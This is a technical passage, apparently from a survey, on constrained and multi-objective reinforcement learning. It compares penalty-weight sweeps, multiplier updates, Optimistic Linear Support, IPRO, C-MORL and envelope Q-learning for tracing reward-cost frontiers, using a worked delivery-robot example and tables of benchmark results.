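If policies may randomise, the slope of a true frontier never increases with cost, so the frontier cannot have the Hopper shape. The later training results for Hopper show how much reward the flat middle could be missing. One method earned an average reward of 1,683 at budgets of both 25 and 400, with average costs of 24.5 and 358 respectively. A fixed weight gave a reward of 1,980 at a cost of 429. Using the fixed-weight policies in 82% of episodes and the budget-25 policies in the rest would give an average cost of 358 and a reward of about 1,927, which is 244 more than the method earned when trained at a budget of 400. The exact gain is uncertain because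 these averages are noisy, with a standard deviation of 623 for the reward of 1,980.

In Push and Hopper, reward dipped slightly as cost rose over some small ranges. R*(d) never falls as d increases, so the dips must come from training or measurement. Spoor and colleagues suggest they come from smoothing over seeds with high variance.

They also describe the running tasks as more restrictive than the navigation tasks because their curves are steeper. But rewards in the running tasks are in the thousands, and dividing them all by 100 would flatten the curves without changing the tasks. Comparing slopes between tasks requires a common scale for reward and cost, though the slope is still informative along a single curve.

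### Fixed, gradient-updated and PID-updated multipliers

Spoor and colleagues then chose two budgets for each task and compared three ways of meeting them: a fixed weight, set where the smoothed cost curve from the sweep crosses the budget; the basic multiplier update, which they call gradient ascent; and the PID update. Each entry gives the average reward, followed by the realised cost.

| Task | Budget | Fixed weight | Gradient update | PID update |
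|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Button | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
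| Push | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 429 | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 / 410 | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |
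| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

The gradient update kept its average cost within the budget in 12 of the 16 settings, and the other two methods each did so in 9. Among the methods that stayed within the budget, the gradient update earned the most reward in 7 settings, PID in 6 and the fixed weight in 2. In Goal at a budget of 25, all three methods exceeded the budget, two by only about 2%. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and that the ranking depends on the budget.

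A policy whose cost falls well below the budget is not necessarily a poor choice. In Circle at a budget of 25, the policy trained with a fixed weight had a cost of only 4.8. PID used nearly the whole budget and earned 2% more reward. A designer who compares only the reward earned within the budget would choose PID and accept almost five times the cost for less than one extra unit of reward.

The Circle results also cast doubt on where that curve bends. Policies with costs of about 4 earned more than 43, so most of the steep part probably lies well below a cost of 20. Smoothing and averaging over seeds would both blur a sharp corner. They may also explain why the fixed weight missed its budget.

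Several of the trained policies are clearly not on the frontier. In HalfCheetah at a budget of 25, the gradient update earned less reward than the fixed weight and had more than four times the cost. In Ant, both adjustable multipliers earned less reward at a budget of 400 than at 25. Ant's fixed weight for the lower budget had an average reward of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so some runs must have failed badly. Failed runs lower the mean, although a designer could discard them.

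Individual runs can also exceed the budget when the average cost is within it. The best result for HalfCheetah at a budget of 400 has an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread that large is possible only if at least one run went over 400.

The PID results are weak evidence about PID control in general because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I both 0.0001 and K_D zero. Stooke and colleagues used K_P values of 0.25 and 1 in their main tests. With K_P at 0.0001, a cost 17.5 over budget raises λ by less than 0.002 through the proportional term, so the method is in effect a slow integral controller. This may explain why PID finished at a cost of 27.5 on Goal with a budget of 10. If λ changes once every 20,000 steps, an overrun of 17.5 throughout the run would add only about 3 to λ, less than the fixed weight of 4.67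 for that budget. λ may therefore still have been rising when training ended.

### Why λ is not a shadow price in this study

On the true frontier, the optimal multiplier equals the slope. The weights in Spoor and colleagues' sweep do not, because they used a rescaling that Stooke and colleagues had proposed. Let g_R be the gradient of the reward, the direction in which to change the network to raise reward fastest, and let g_C be the gradient of the cost. Ordinary training with a fixed weight moves the network along g_R − λg_C. The rescaled version moves it along

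g_R − λβg_C, where β = |g_R| / |g_C|,

and divides the step by 1 + λ to keep its size steady. The weight on cost in the original units is therefore λβ, which changes during training. If the gradients have lengths 6 and 2, then β = 3 and a λ of 0.5 acts as a weight of 1.5. If both lengths are later 2, the same λ acts as a weight of 0.5.

Rescaling makes settings easier to reuse. Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards of one task by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without rescaling, training went very differently in the three cases, because the multiplier needed to be 100 times larger for the largest rewards than for the smallest. With rescaling, training was nearly identical in all three.

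However, the designer can no longer read the slope from λ. In the table, reward rose by about 23 units per unit of cost in Walker2d as the cost increased from 3.0 to 22.6, and by about 1 in Goal as the cost increased from 9.1 to 25.5. Yet the fixed weights for a budget of 25 were 1.19 in Walker2d and 2.31 in Goal.

With exact gradients, the rescaled rule would not produce intermediate trade-offs. If λ is below 1, the reward part of each step is longer than the cost part, so every small step raises the reward until it can rise no further. If λ is above 1, every small step lowers the cost. Spoor and colleagues still got intermediate trade-offs, probably because real gradients are noisy. Noise adds to both measured lengths and prevents β from adjusting fully. The points on their curves are still valid, because a policy's cost and reward don't depend on how it was trained.

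### How the curve depends on the learning algorithm

The task determines the true frontier, so if two algorithms give different curves, at least one curve lies below it. Spoor and colleagues repeated their Circle sweep with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience and gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. With 15 weights and five seeds, SAC's curve had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO achieved the better trade-off. They treat this result as preliminary, and more tuning might have improved SAC's curve.

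Changing the training settings can matter as much as changing the algorithm. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping parameter from 0.3 to 0.1 on a task in which a robot pushes a block, the rewards of three constrained versions of PPO rose from a range of 25 to 34 to about 81. In their wider tests of three multiplier and trust-region methods, cost stayed close to the budget under most settings, while reward depended strongly on general learning settings and much less on safety settings. A budget sweep with the original clipping value could therefore have produced points at the right costs but with less than half the attainable reward.

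*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* reports rewards of 3,075 in Walker2d and 2,803 in HalfCheetah for the PPO multiplier method trained at a budget of 20. Both are within about 2% of the rewards that Spoor and colleagues got at slightly higher costs with the gradient update. This agreement suggests that others can reproduce the PPO curve in these tasks, but it doesn't establish that the curve is the true frontier, because two studies that use the same algorithm can fall short in the same way.

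The algorithm even affects whether a budget appears to matter. In a task where a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO without a constraint stayed within the budget of 25, while SAC without a constraint exceeded it. A designer who tried only PPO might conclude that a larger budget would not increase reward there. With a multiplier, SAC earned 4,988 within the budget and PPO earned 2,719. In two other tasks, PPO with a multiplier did better, while SAC left most of the budget unused, with costs of 5.4 and 0.4.

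A designer can raise the estimated curve by pooling policies from several algorithms and plotting each at its realised cost. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven constrained or cost-penalised algorithms and unconstrained PPO on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with a budget of 25. No algorithm supplied the best policy in as many as half of the 24 settings. The PPO multiplier method stayed within the budget in 96% of settings but had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O, which increases its penalty when the policy exceeds the budget, had the highest reward in eight settings but exceeded the budget in 29% of the 24.

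## How should the next budget or weight be chosen?

With an evenly spaced grid, many runs return policies that the designer already has. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot trains it at eight penalty weights, from 0.25 to 3.75 in steps of 0.5. The two lowest weights return route C, the next four return B and the two highest return A, so five of the eight runs repeat a route already found. In the sensor problem of Luo and Pappas, a grid with steps of 10 would return the same vertex seven times, because that vertex was optimal for penalties from 108.7 to 178.1.

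A grid can also miss a vertex, because each vertex is optimal only for weights between the slopes of the two edges that meet there. If those slopes are 2.1 and 1.9, a randomly placed grid with steps of 0.5 has a 60% chance of missing the vertex. The loss can be large if the edges are long. If each edge spans 100 units of cost, the vertex lies 10 units of reward above the line joining its neighbours.

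Evenly spaced budgets also waste runs. For a robot that can mix routes, trying every whole-number budget from 0 to 10 takes 11 runs, but the results at 0, 2 and 6 determine the entire curve. The curve is straight between those budgets, so mixing routes reaches the points there without more training, and every budget above 6 returns route C again. The designer doesn't know beforehand where the corners are, so adaptive methods use earlier results to choose the next run.

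### Optimistic Linear Support

Optimistic Linear Support (OLS), introduced by Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek in 2014, uses the same geometry as the model-checking method of Forejt and colleagues and tries the most promising weight first. Let h_S(λ) be the highest score J_R − λJ_C among the policies found so far. Like h(λ), h_S(λ) consists of straight pieces, and a corner weight is one where two pieces meet.

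*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes the loop for a version that trains neural networks. The algorithm first runs the extreme weights, which each put all the weight on one objective. If a run returns a policy that improves the set, the algorithm adds the policy, deletes the corner weights it makes obsolete and computes the new ones. It then ranks the corner weights by the gap between the current best score and an optimistic upper bound.

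For the robot, OLS begins with the same three runs as the model-checking method, which find A, C and then B. Before the third run, the designer knows only that no policy has a cost below 0 or a reward above 12. A hypothetical policy with cost 0 and reward 12 would score 12 at the corner weight of 5/3. A and C score 2 at that weight, so the possible improvement is 10.

There are now two corner weights, 3 (between A and B) and 1 (between B and C). At a weight of 3, the best routes found so far score 2 and the bounds from earlier runs allow at most 4.67, a possible improvement of about 2.67. At a weight of 1, the best routes score 6 and the bounds allow at most 7.6, a possible improvement of about 1.6. Runs at both weights find nothing better, and the frontier is complete after five runs.

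Testing only the corner weights is enough because the true best score h(λ) is convex. Between two neighbouring corner weights, h_S is a straight line, so h − h_S is also convex and is largest at one of those two weights. If no run at a corner weight improves the score, no run at any other weight can. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this result, which Roijers proved in 2016, and uses it to choose training weights for an agent that starts from demonstrations.

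The possible improvement is also an error bound in units of reward. After the third run, the unexplored area on a plot of reward against cost consists of two triangles, one up to 2.67 high above the edge from A to B and the other up to 1.6 high above the edge from B to C. If the designer stops there, the curve through A, B and C is at most 2.67 below R*(d) at any budget. A run at a weight of 3 removes the taller triangle and lowers the bound to 1.6.

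The ranking depends on how the designer scales the weights. Most multi-objective methods use weights that sum to 1, which divides the score J_R − λJ_C by 1 + λ. The possible improvements then become 0.67 at λ = 3 and 0.8 at λ = 1, so the algorithm tests the edge from B to C first. A designer who stopped after four runs would have an error bound of 2.67 units of reward instead of 1.6.

*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that its corner-weight method, GPI-LS, ends with a full convex coverage set when states and actions are finite. The method must end because a finite model has finitely many deterministic policies, and therefore finitely many possible corner weights, and GPI-LS never tests one twice. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022) reports that its method had learned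 the complete convex coverage set at the 13th iteration in Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine game with ten treasures. If all ten treasures are vertices, an exact method needs at least 10 runs to find them and at least 19 in total to confirm every edge as well.

### What an inexact learner does to the bound

The upper bounds assume that each run finds the best possible score at its weight. If the robot's run at weight 5/3 misses B, OLS stops after three runs with an apparent error of zero.

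An error with a known bound in each run does much less harm. Suppose every run is guaranteed to score within 0.5 of the best at its weight. When the algorithm stops, h then exceeds h_S by at most 0.5 at every corner weight and, by convexity, at every other weight. The mixed frontier is therefore within 0.5 units of reward of the true frontier at every budget, so errors from separate runs don't add up. But deep reinforcement learning provides no such guarantee. Mossalam and colleagues, who combined OLS with deep Q-networks, acknowledge that they can't give an upper bound on the approximation quality. With learned policies, the possible improvement is useful for deciding what to run next, but it doesn't prove that the frontier is accurate.

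The designer can detect some failed runs without further training by scoring every stored policy at every weight already tried. Suppose a run at λ = 2 returned policy A, which scores 2, and a later run finds policy B, which scores 4 at the same weight. The earlier run failed, so the designer should replace A with B at that weight and raise the upper bound there to at least 4. The check misses this failure if no run ever finds B.

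### Choosing budgets by the same principle

The designer can also use concavity to find the budget where the best reward is most uncertain, and try that budget next. Suppose exact solutions show that the robot's best rewards are 2, 8 and 12 at budgets of 0, 2 and 6, and the designer knows that no policy earns more than 12. Between budgets of 2 and 6, the true curve cannot lie below the straight line joining its points at those two budgets. It also cannot rise above the extended line through its points at budgets of 0 and 2, because its slope never increases. With the cap of 12, the gap between the upper and lower limits is widest at a budget of 10/3, where R*(d) could be anywhere from 9.33 to 12.

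A run at that budget returns 9.33, which is on the lower line. A concave curve that touches this line between the line's endpoints must follow it from one endpoint to the other, so this one run confirms the whole edge.

An exact solver can do even better if it also reports the optimal multiplier. At a budget of 3, it returns a reward of 9 and a multiplier of 1, which shows that no policy with cost c can earn more than 6 + c. This bound is the line through B and C, found by solving at just one budget between them. The shortcut requires the multiplier to equal the line's slope, which the rescaled multipliers in Spoor and colleagues' experiments do not. With a trained policy, the designer has to rely on measured costs and rewards, and an apparent gap may only reflect poor training.

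### Splitting the outcome space

All these rules assume that policies can be mixed. If the robot must commit to one route, route D (cost 4, reward 9) belongs on the frontier but cannot be found by choosing a weight. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) proposes Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which can reach such points. IPRO chooses a pair of values, called a referent, instead of a weight, and looks for a policy strictly better than the referent on both objectives.

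IPRO first optimises each objective alone, which gives routes A and C for the robot. Any other undominated route must lie in the rectangle between them, with a cost between 0 and 6 and a reward between 2 and 12. IPRO takes the rectangle's worst corner, cost 6 and reward 2, as its referent and passes it to a subroutine called a Pareto oracle. If the oracle finds a policy, IPRO excludes the points that policy dominates, which are irrelevant, and the points strictly better than it, which no policy can reach. This leaves two smaller rectangles, one on each side. If the oracle finds nothing, IPRO discards the whole rectangle.

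With two objectives, the method searches the largest remaining rectangle first. The error bound in the table is the greatest distance, in cost or reward, from a rectangle's best corner to the nearest route already found.

| Referent: the route must have | Result | Error bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (A and C already found) | – | 6 |
| Cost below 6, reward above 2 | B | 4 |
| Cost below 6, reward above 8 | D | 2 |
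| Cost below 2, reward above 2 | None | 2 |
| Cost below 6, reward above 9 | None | 1 |
| Cost below 4, reward above 8 | None | 0 |

IPRO takes seven runs, two more than OLS, but it finds D. D earns more than 8 at a cost below 6, so it satisfies the second referent even though it lies below the line from B to C.

Each oracle query can be posed as a constrained MDP. For the first referent, the solver maximises reward minus cost, with a budget slightly below 6 and a required reward slightly above 2. B scores 6 and D scores 5, so it returns B. Röpke and colleagues prove that this construction is valid for any class of policies. If the model is known and finite and policies may randomise, each query takes polynomial time. For deterministic policies, each query is still a hard problem, although the method reduces the number of queries.

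In their experiments, they used a different oracle, which scores a policy mainly by its smaller margin over the referent. For a policy with cost J_C and reward J_R, and a referent with cost c₀ and reward r₀, the main part of the score is

min((c₀ − J_C) / cost range, (J_R − r₀) / reward range).

With the referent at cost 6 and reward 8, D beats it by 2/6 on cost and 1/10 on reward, so D scores 0.1, the smaller margin. B has no margin on reward and C has none on cost, so both score 0. Unlike in a weighted sum, a large margin on one quantity cannot make up for a missing margin on the other. Adding a small term for the total margin breaks ties.

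The agents also received their running totals of reward as an input. This memory lets a deterministic policy alternate between collecting and delivering packages, when it might otherwise have to take the same action every time it returns to a state.

Röpke and colleagues combined IPRO with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, and with deep Q-networks (DQN). They compared these three versions with GPI-LS, envelope Q-learning and Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) on three tasks, with five seeds each. The table gives the average worst-case distance from the reference frontier, so lower is better.

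| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | MO-Reacher (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The version of Deep Sea Treasure used here has policies that, like route D, lie in recesses of the frontier, and the two methods that rely on linear weights had the largest errors. Those methods did best on Minecart, which was designed to have a frontier without such recesses. In MO-Reacher, where a robot arm has to get close to four targets, IPRO's error ranged from 2.84 to 15.02 depending on the learning algorithm. IPRO chose referents by the same rule with all three algorithms, so the quality of each run mattered more there than the choice of the next one. IPRO tended to need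 more experience than PCN because it learns one policy at a time.

IPRO can correct some of the oracle's mistakes, but only if a later query exposes them. Suppose the first query returns a poor route with cost 4 and reward 7. IPRO assumes that no route is strictly better, but its next query, for a cost below 4 and a reward above 2, returns B. This contradicts the earlier result, so IPRO replaces the poor route with B and replays the later steps, reusing their results where it can. If the first query instead wrongly finds nothing, IPRO discards the only rectangle, so no later query can expose the mistake and the search ends with only A and C.

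### Extending trained policies into the gaps

C-MORL, a method by Liu and colleagues, trains a few policies at evenly spaced weights and then trains some of them further to move along the frontier, so later runs don't start from scratch. In tasks with two objectives, it usually starts with six policies and extends five at a time.

C-MORL selects policies that have distant neighbours, and it always includes the policies at the extremes. A policy's crowd distance is the sum, over the objectives, of the gap between its neighbours on either side divided by that objective's full range. If the robot has found all four routes, B's neighbours are A and D. They differ by 4 in cost and 7 in reward, so B's crowd distance is 4/6 + 7/10, or about 1.37. D's is about 1.07, so C-MORL would extend B first.

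For each selected policy, C-MORL raises one objective while keeping every other objective above a fraction β of its latest value. With β = 0.9, a score of 50 on the second objective may fall to 45 while training improves the first, and then to 40.5 at the next step. The method repeats this for each objective and stores the policies it produces along the way.

The rule works only for objectives with positive totals. If the designer records a cost of 10 as a reward of −10, the limit becomes −9, which the current policy violates. The designer can add a constant to make the totals positive or set a cost budget directly.

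Liu and colleagues enforce the limits with a logarithmic penalty that grows steeply as a policy approaches a limit. If the optimisation is otherwise exact and some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare, the penalty lowers the chosen objective by at most (n − 1)/t, where n is the number of objectives and t is a setting. With n = 2 and t = 20, the reduction is at most 0.05, which is negligible when average scores are in the hundreds, and training error is a much larger concern.

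They tested C-MORL on ten tasks with between two and nine objectives, including simulated robots, a lunar lander and the heating of an office building. It had the highest average hypervolume in all ten and the highest expected utility in nine. The lead was sometimes small, as in the three tasks with two objectives:

| Task | Objectives | C-MORL hypervolume (×10⁵) | Best other method (×10⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
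| Hopper | Speed, jump height | 1.39 ± 0.01 | 1.26 ± 0.01 |
| Ant | Speed in two directions | 3.13 ± 0.20 | 3.10 ± 0.25 |
| Humanoid | Speed, control cost | 3.43 ± 0.06 | 3.30 ± 0.05 |

Humanoid is the closest of these to a reward–cost problem, and C-MORL's hypervolume there was 4% larger. Liu and colleagues claim gains of up to 35%. That figure matches Hopper with three objectives, where C-MORL scored 2.29 and GPI-LS scored 1.70. But MORL/D scored 1.94 in the same comparison, and C-MORL's gain over it was 18%.

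These results compare whole algorithms, but a separate test changed only the rule for selecting policies to extend. On Ant with three objectives, selection by crowd distance gave a hypervolume of 4.10 ± 0.14, and random selection gave 3.91 ± 0.31. With three runs of each, a 5% difference is too small to establish that the rule helps. Changing β from 0.5 to 0.9 raised the score on the two-objective Ant task from 3.05 to 3.08, which is well within the variation between runs.

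C-MORL's running time is proportional to the number of objectives, the number of extension steps and the number of policies extended. On a building task with nine objectives, three competing methods exceeded a 100-hour limit. C-MORL used 1.5 million steps of experience in total on each two-objective task, while the weight sweep by Spoor and colleagues used 35 million for each policy. The tasks differ, so these figures don't show which method is more efficient. The 1.5 million steps may also be too few, since doubling the experience on Hopper raised the hypervolume from 1.39 to 1.45. With 1.5 million steps, starting with 11 policies instead of 6 lowered the hypervolume to 1.32 because each policy received less training.

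Liu and colleagues report that in some tasks the extension steps did not move policies far enough in certain directions, leaving parts of the frontier unexplored. *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds the frontier by tracking policies along it. It reports larger hypervolumes and significantly less interaction with the environment than competing methods on seven robot control tasks.

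### Predicting which weight will help

Bayesian optimisation treats each training run as an expensive experiment. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the cost and reward at every untried weight, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A common rule for choosing the next run is expected hypervolume improvement. *Query-Efficient Quantum Multi-Objective Optimization for Materials Configuration Search via Bayesian Weight Selection* (2026) applies it to weights for a quantum optimiser. If S is the set of results so far, the next weight is the λ that maximises

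E[HV(S ∪ {result at λ}) − HV(S)].

Suppose the robot has found A and C, and the reference point has cost 10 and reward 0. The hypervolume is 60, and adding B would raise it to 84. Suppose also that the model gives a weight of 2 an even chance of returning A or B, and a weight of 0.5 a 90% chance of returning C and a 10% chance of returning B. The expected improvements are 12 and 2.4, so the designer should try 2 next. This rule avoids weights that are likely to repeat a known policy, but unlike OLS, it cannot prove that nothing is missing.

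*Sample-Efficient Pareto Front Modeling for Energy-Aware Reinforcement Learning Using Bayesian Optimization* (Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with an even grid of weights. The agents controlled the pitch of a real laboratory device, the Quanser Aero 2, and traded control performance against energy use. Bayesian optimisation consistently gave a larger hypervolume and a wider spread of policies, with fewer evaluations. This is direct evidence against even grids, but it covers only one device and one kind of movement.

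Bayesian optimisation may need many runs before it outperforms random search. *Towards Autonomous Commissioning of Industrial Drives via Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tuned motor controllers without reinforcement learning. With few trials, the two methods found about the same number of undominated settings, partly because all the methods tested shared the same initial phase. With more trials, Bayesian optimisation found substantially more. A designer limited to ten training runs may spend half of them collecting enough data for the model to make useful predictions.

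Gaussian processes, a common choice of model, usually assume that similar weights give similar results. This is plausible for a motor whose behaviour changes gradually with the weight. But the delivery robot's result stays at B for every weight between 1 and 3 and then jumps to A, which a smooth model would fit poorly.

### Restricting the search to acceptable costs

The designer may need only part of the frontier. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki et al., 2022) treats reward and costs as separate objectives and learns which weighting of them will meet the constraints. Training updates the weighting and the policy in parallel, so the designer can look for an acceptable point without first completing a sweep of weightings. The ordinary multiplier method is one instance of this framework.

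Another version learns a set of policies that satisfy the constraint, for designers who don't know the exact constraint beforehand. C-MORL instead aims to fill in the whole frontier, including parts that no user would accept.

If the agent may mix policies, leaving out those that exceed the largest budget can lower the best reward. Suppose the robot's budget will never exceed 4. A search restricted to policies within that budget would leave out route C, which has a cost of 6. But the best mixture for a budget of 3 uses C for a quarter of the deliveries and earns 1 more than B alone. The search should therefore include the first vertex beyond the largest budget, unless a cost of 6 is unacceptable on any single delivery.

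*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a safety limit applies to a quantity that is not one of the frontier's axes, the designer generally can't obtain the safe frontier by computing the unconstrained one and deleting its unsafe policies. Suppose two routes use the same energy, and the unsafe one earns a reward of 10 while the safe one earns 9. A frontier of reward against energy contains only the unsafe route, because the algorithm discards the safe one as dominated. Deleting the unsafe route afterward leaves a gap, so the algorithm has to apply the constraint during the search.

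### When to stop

An exact sweep can stop once the largest possible improvement falls below a tolerance ε. The resulting set of policies, called an ε-convex coverage set, contains a policy within ε of the best score for every weight. If the score is J_R − λJ_C and policies can be mixed, the computed frontier is also within ε units of reward of the true one at every budget. If the weights instead sum to 1, the reward error can reach ε(1 + λ), so a tolerance of 0.5 permits an error of 2 where the slope λ is 3.

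Some methods also have a maximum number of runs that is known in advance. With a perfect oracle and two objectives, IPRO needs at most k₁ + k₂ − 1 iterations after its initial runs, where k₁ and k₂ are the ranges of cost and reward divided by the tolerance and rounded up. If both ranges are 100 and the tolerance is 10, the limit is 19. A third objective with the same range raises the limit to 271. *ROBBO* (Boffadossi, Leonesio and Fagiano) gives a similar guarantee for general problems with two objectives and a continuous frontier. It computes the maximum number of points beforehand and keeps the worst error in each objective within a user-set tolerance.

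These limits don't hold for trained policies, and a hypervolume that has stopped rising is a poor substitute for them. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* notes that a diverse set of poor policies can have a high hypervolume even when its average score across weights is low. The hypervolume can also stop rising because several runs in a row failed in the same way.

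Measurement noise sets a practical lower limit for the tolerance. Suppose three policies with evenly spaced costs lie on a straight edge, and the evaluator measures each reward with an independent standard error of 1. Half the time, the middle policy will appear to lie above the line joining the other two. OLS would then treat it as a vertex and create two corner weights to test, although the true frontier has no vertex there. The middle policy's measured height above the line has a standard error of √1.5, or about 1.2, so a height below about 2.4 could easily be noise. Running more episodes of the three existing policies would show whether the difference is real, with much less computation than training two new ones.

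## What do envelope Q-learning and other vector-valued methods recover?

Optimistic Linear Support and the other adaptive methods need a training run, or an extension of one, for each new point on the curve. Vector-valued methods train one network that contains a policy for every weight. At best, this network recovers the convex coverage set, the same corners that a perfect weight sweep would find. The designer must still work out which weight meets a given budget.

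### A value for each objective

Q-learning estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. This estimate is the Q-value. After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

With one reward and one cost, the network can output a vector Q for each action, containing the expected total reward and the negative of the expected total cost. For the delivery robot, route C has the vector (12, −6). The user supplies weights w = (w_R, w_C) that sum to 1, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted score, w·Q. These weights correspond to a penalty weight of λ = w_C / w_R, so (2/3, 1/3) gives λ = 0.5.

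In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues gave the network the weights on reward and cost as an extra input. Its output Q(s, a, w) estimates the reward and cost of taking action a in state s and then acting well for the weights w. The weights do not affect how the environment responds to an action, so a step recorded under one set of weights can train the network for any other.

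However, a network that trains mostly on recent weights can forget what it learned for earlier ones. Abels and colleagues therefore use each sampled step twice, once with the current weights and once with random past weights. They also keep a separate store of complete episodes whose totals vary widely, so an agent that has long avoided cost still has high-cost, high-reward episodes to learn from. This store improved every algorithm they tested.

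### The scalarised and envelope updates

Abels and colleagues use a scalarised update. For a step with reward vector r that leads to state s′, the target is

y = r + γ Q(s′, a*, w), where a* maximises w·Q(s′, a′, w) over all actions a′.

In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan replaced this with the envelope update, which also searches the vectors that the network has learned for other weights:

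y = r + γ Q(s′, a*, w*), where a* and w* maximise w·Q(s′, a′, w′) over all actions a′ and weights w′.

The score always uses the user's weights w. Only the vectors come from elsewhere.

Suppose the robot takes a step with reward 1 and no cost and arrives at the depot. The weights are (2/3, 1/3) and γ is 0.9. At these weights, the network's best estimate for the depot is route D, (9, −4), which scores 6 − 1.33 = 4.67. Under weights that penalise cost less, the network has already learned about route C, (12, −6), which scores 8 − 2 = 6 at the current weights. The two updates give these targets:

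| Update | Vector used | Target | Score of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalarised | (9, −4) | (9.1, −3.6) | 4.87 |
| Envelope | (12, −6) | (11.8, −5.4) | 6.07 |

The envelope target is valid because the robot could take route C from the depot. With the scalarised update, the network would have to learn route C's value again at these weights.

The wider search can also spread mistakes. If the network had wrongly stored route C as (15, −6), the update would copy the error to every weight for which this vector scores highest. Yang and colleagues use double Q-learning to reduce this risk, with one copy of the network choosing the action and weights and an older copy supplying the vector.

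### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Yang and colleagues analyse an exact version of the update that revises every estimate at once. They write it as an operator T:

(TQ)(s, a, w) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a*, w*)],

where the expectation is over the next state. They measure the distance between two sets of estimates by the largest difference in score:

d(Q, Q′) = sup over s, a and w of |w·Q(s, a, w) − w·Q′(s, a, w)|.

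Their theorem states that T is a contraction, meaning d(TQ, TQ′) ≤ γ d(Q, Q′). Repeated updates would bring any starting estimates to the best possible score at every weight. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds would remove 90% of the initial error.

The distance d is only a pseudo-metric, because two different sets of estimates can be at distance zero. At weights (1/2, 1/2), routes B and C both score 3, so the distance between a prediction of B and a prediction of C is zero, although their costs are 2 and 6. Convergence in d therefore guarantees the score at each pair of weights but not the cost, which a budget restricts.

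Such ties also give a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Suppose two networks predict B at the depot for every weight, except that the first predicts C at (1/2, 1/2). The distance d between them is zero. In an update at (2/3, 1/3), the first network can use C, which scores 6, while the second has only B, which scores 4.67. After discounting, the updated scores differ by 1.2, so the distance has grown. The last step of the published proof compares scores at one weight for vectors predicted for another, a difference that d does not measure.

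The estimates still converge to the best scores if each round updates every state, action and weight. After the first full round, the vector stored for each weight uses the best continuation for that weight, so no vector stored under another weight can score higher for it. The search over other weights then changes nothing, and each score follows the ordinary Q-learning update, which is a contraction. The scalarised update converges to the same scores. The envelope update can therefore help only when the estimates for different weights have not all been updated together, which is normal in deep reinforcement learning because each batch covers only a few states and weights.

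### Training a network on vectors

Yang and colleagues train the network with two losses. The first compares the whole vector with its target, and the second compares only the scores:

L_A = average of ‖y − Q(s, a, w)‖²

L_B = average of |w·y − w·Q(s, a, w)|

L = (1 − κ) L_A + κ L_B

During training, κ rises from 0 to 1. The frontier contains many separate solutions, which makes L_A hard to minimise. L_B is too flat to use alone, because many vectors have the same score. For example, at weights (2/3, 1/3), the vector (9, 0) scores 6, just as route C does. A network that predicted (9, 0) for route C would have an L_B of zero but an L_A of 3² + 6² = 45.

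If κ reaches 1, nothing in the last stage of training keeps the cost estimates accurate, so designers who plan to read costs from the network may prefer to stop raising κ before then. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) applies envelope Q-learning to traffic signals that give priority to public transport, and raises κ only to 0.3. Operators can change the preference weights while the controller is running, without retraining it.

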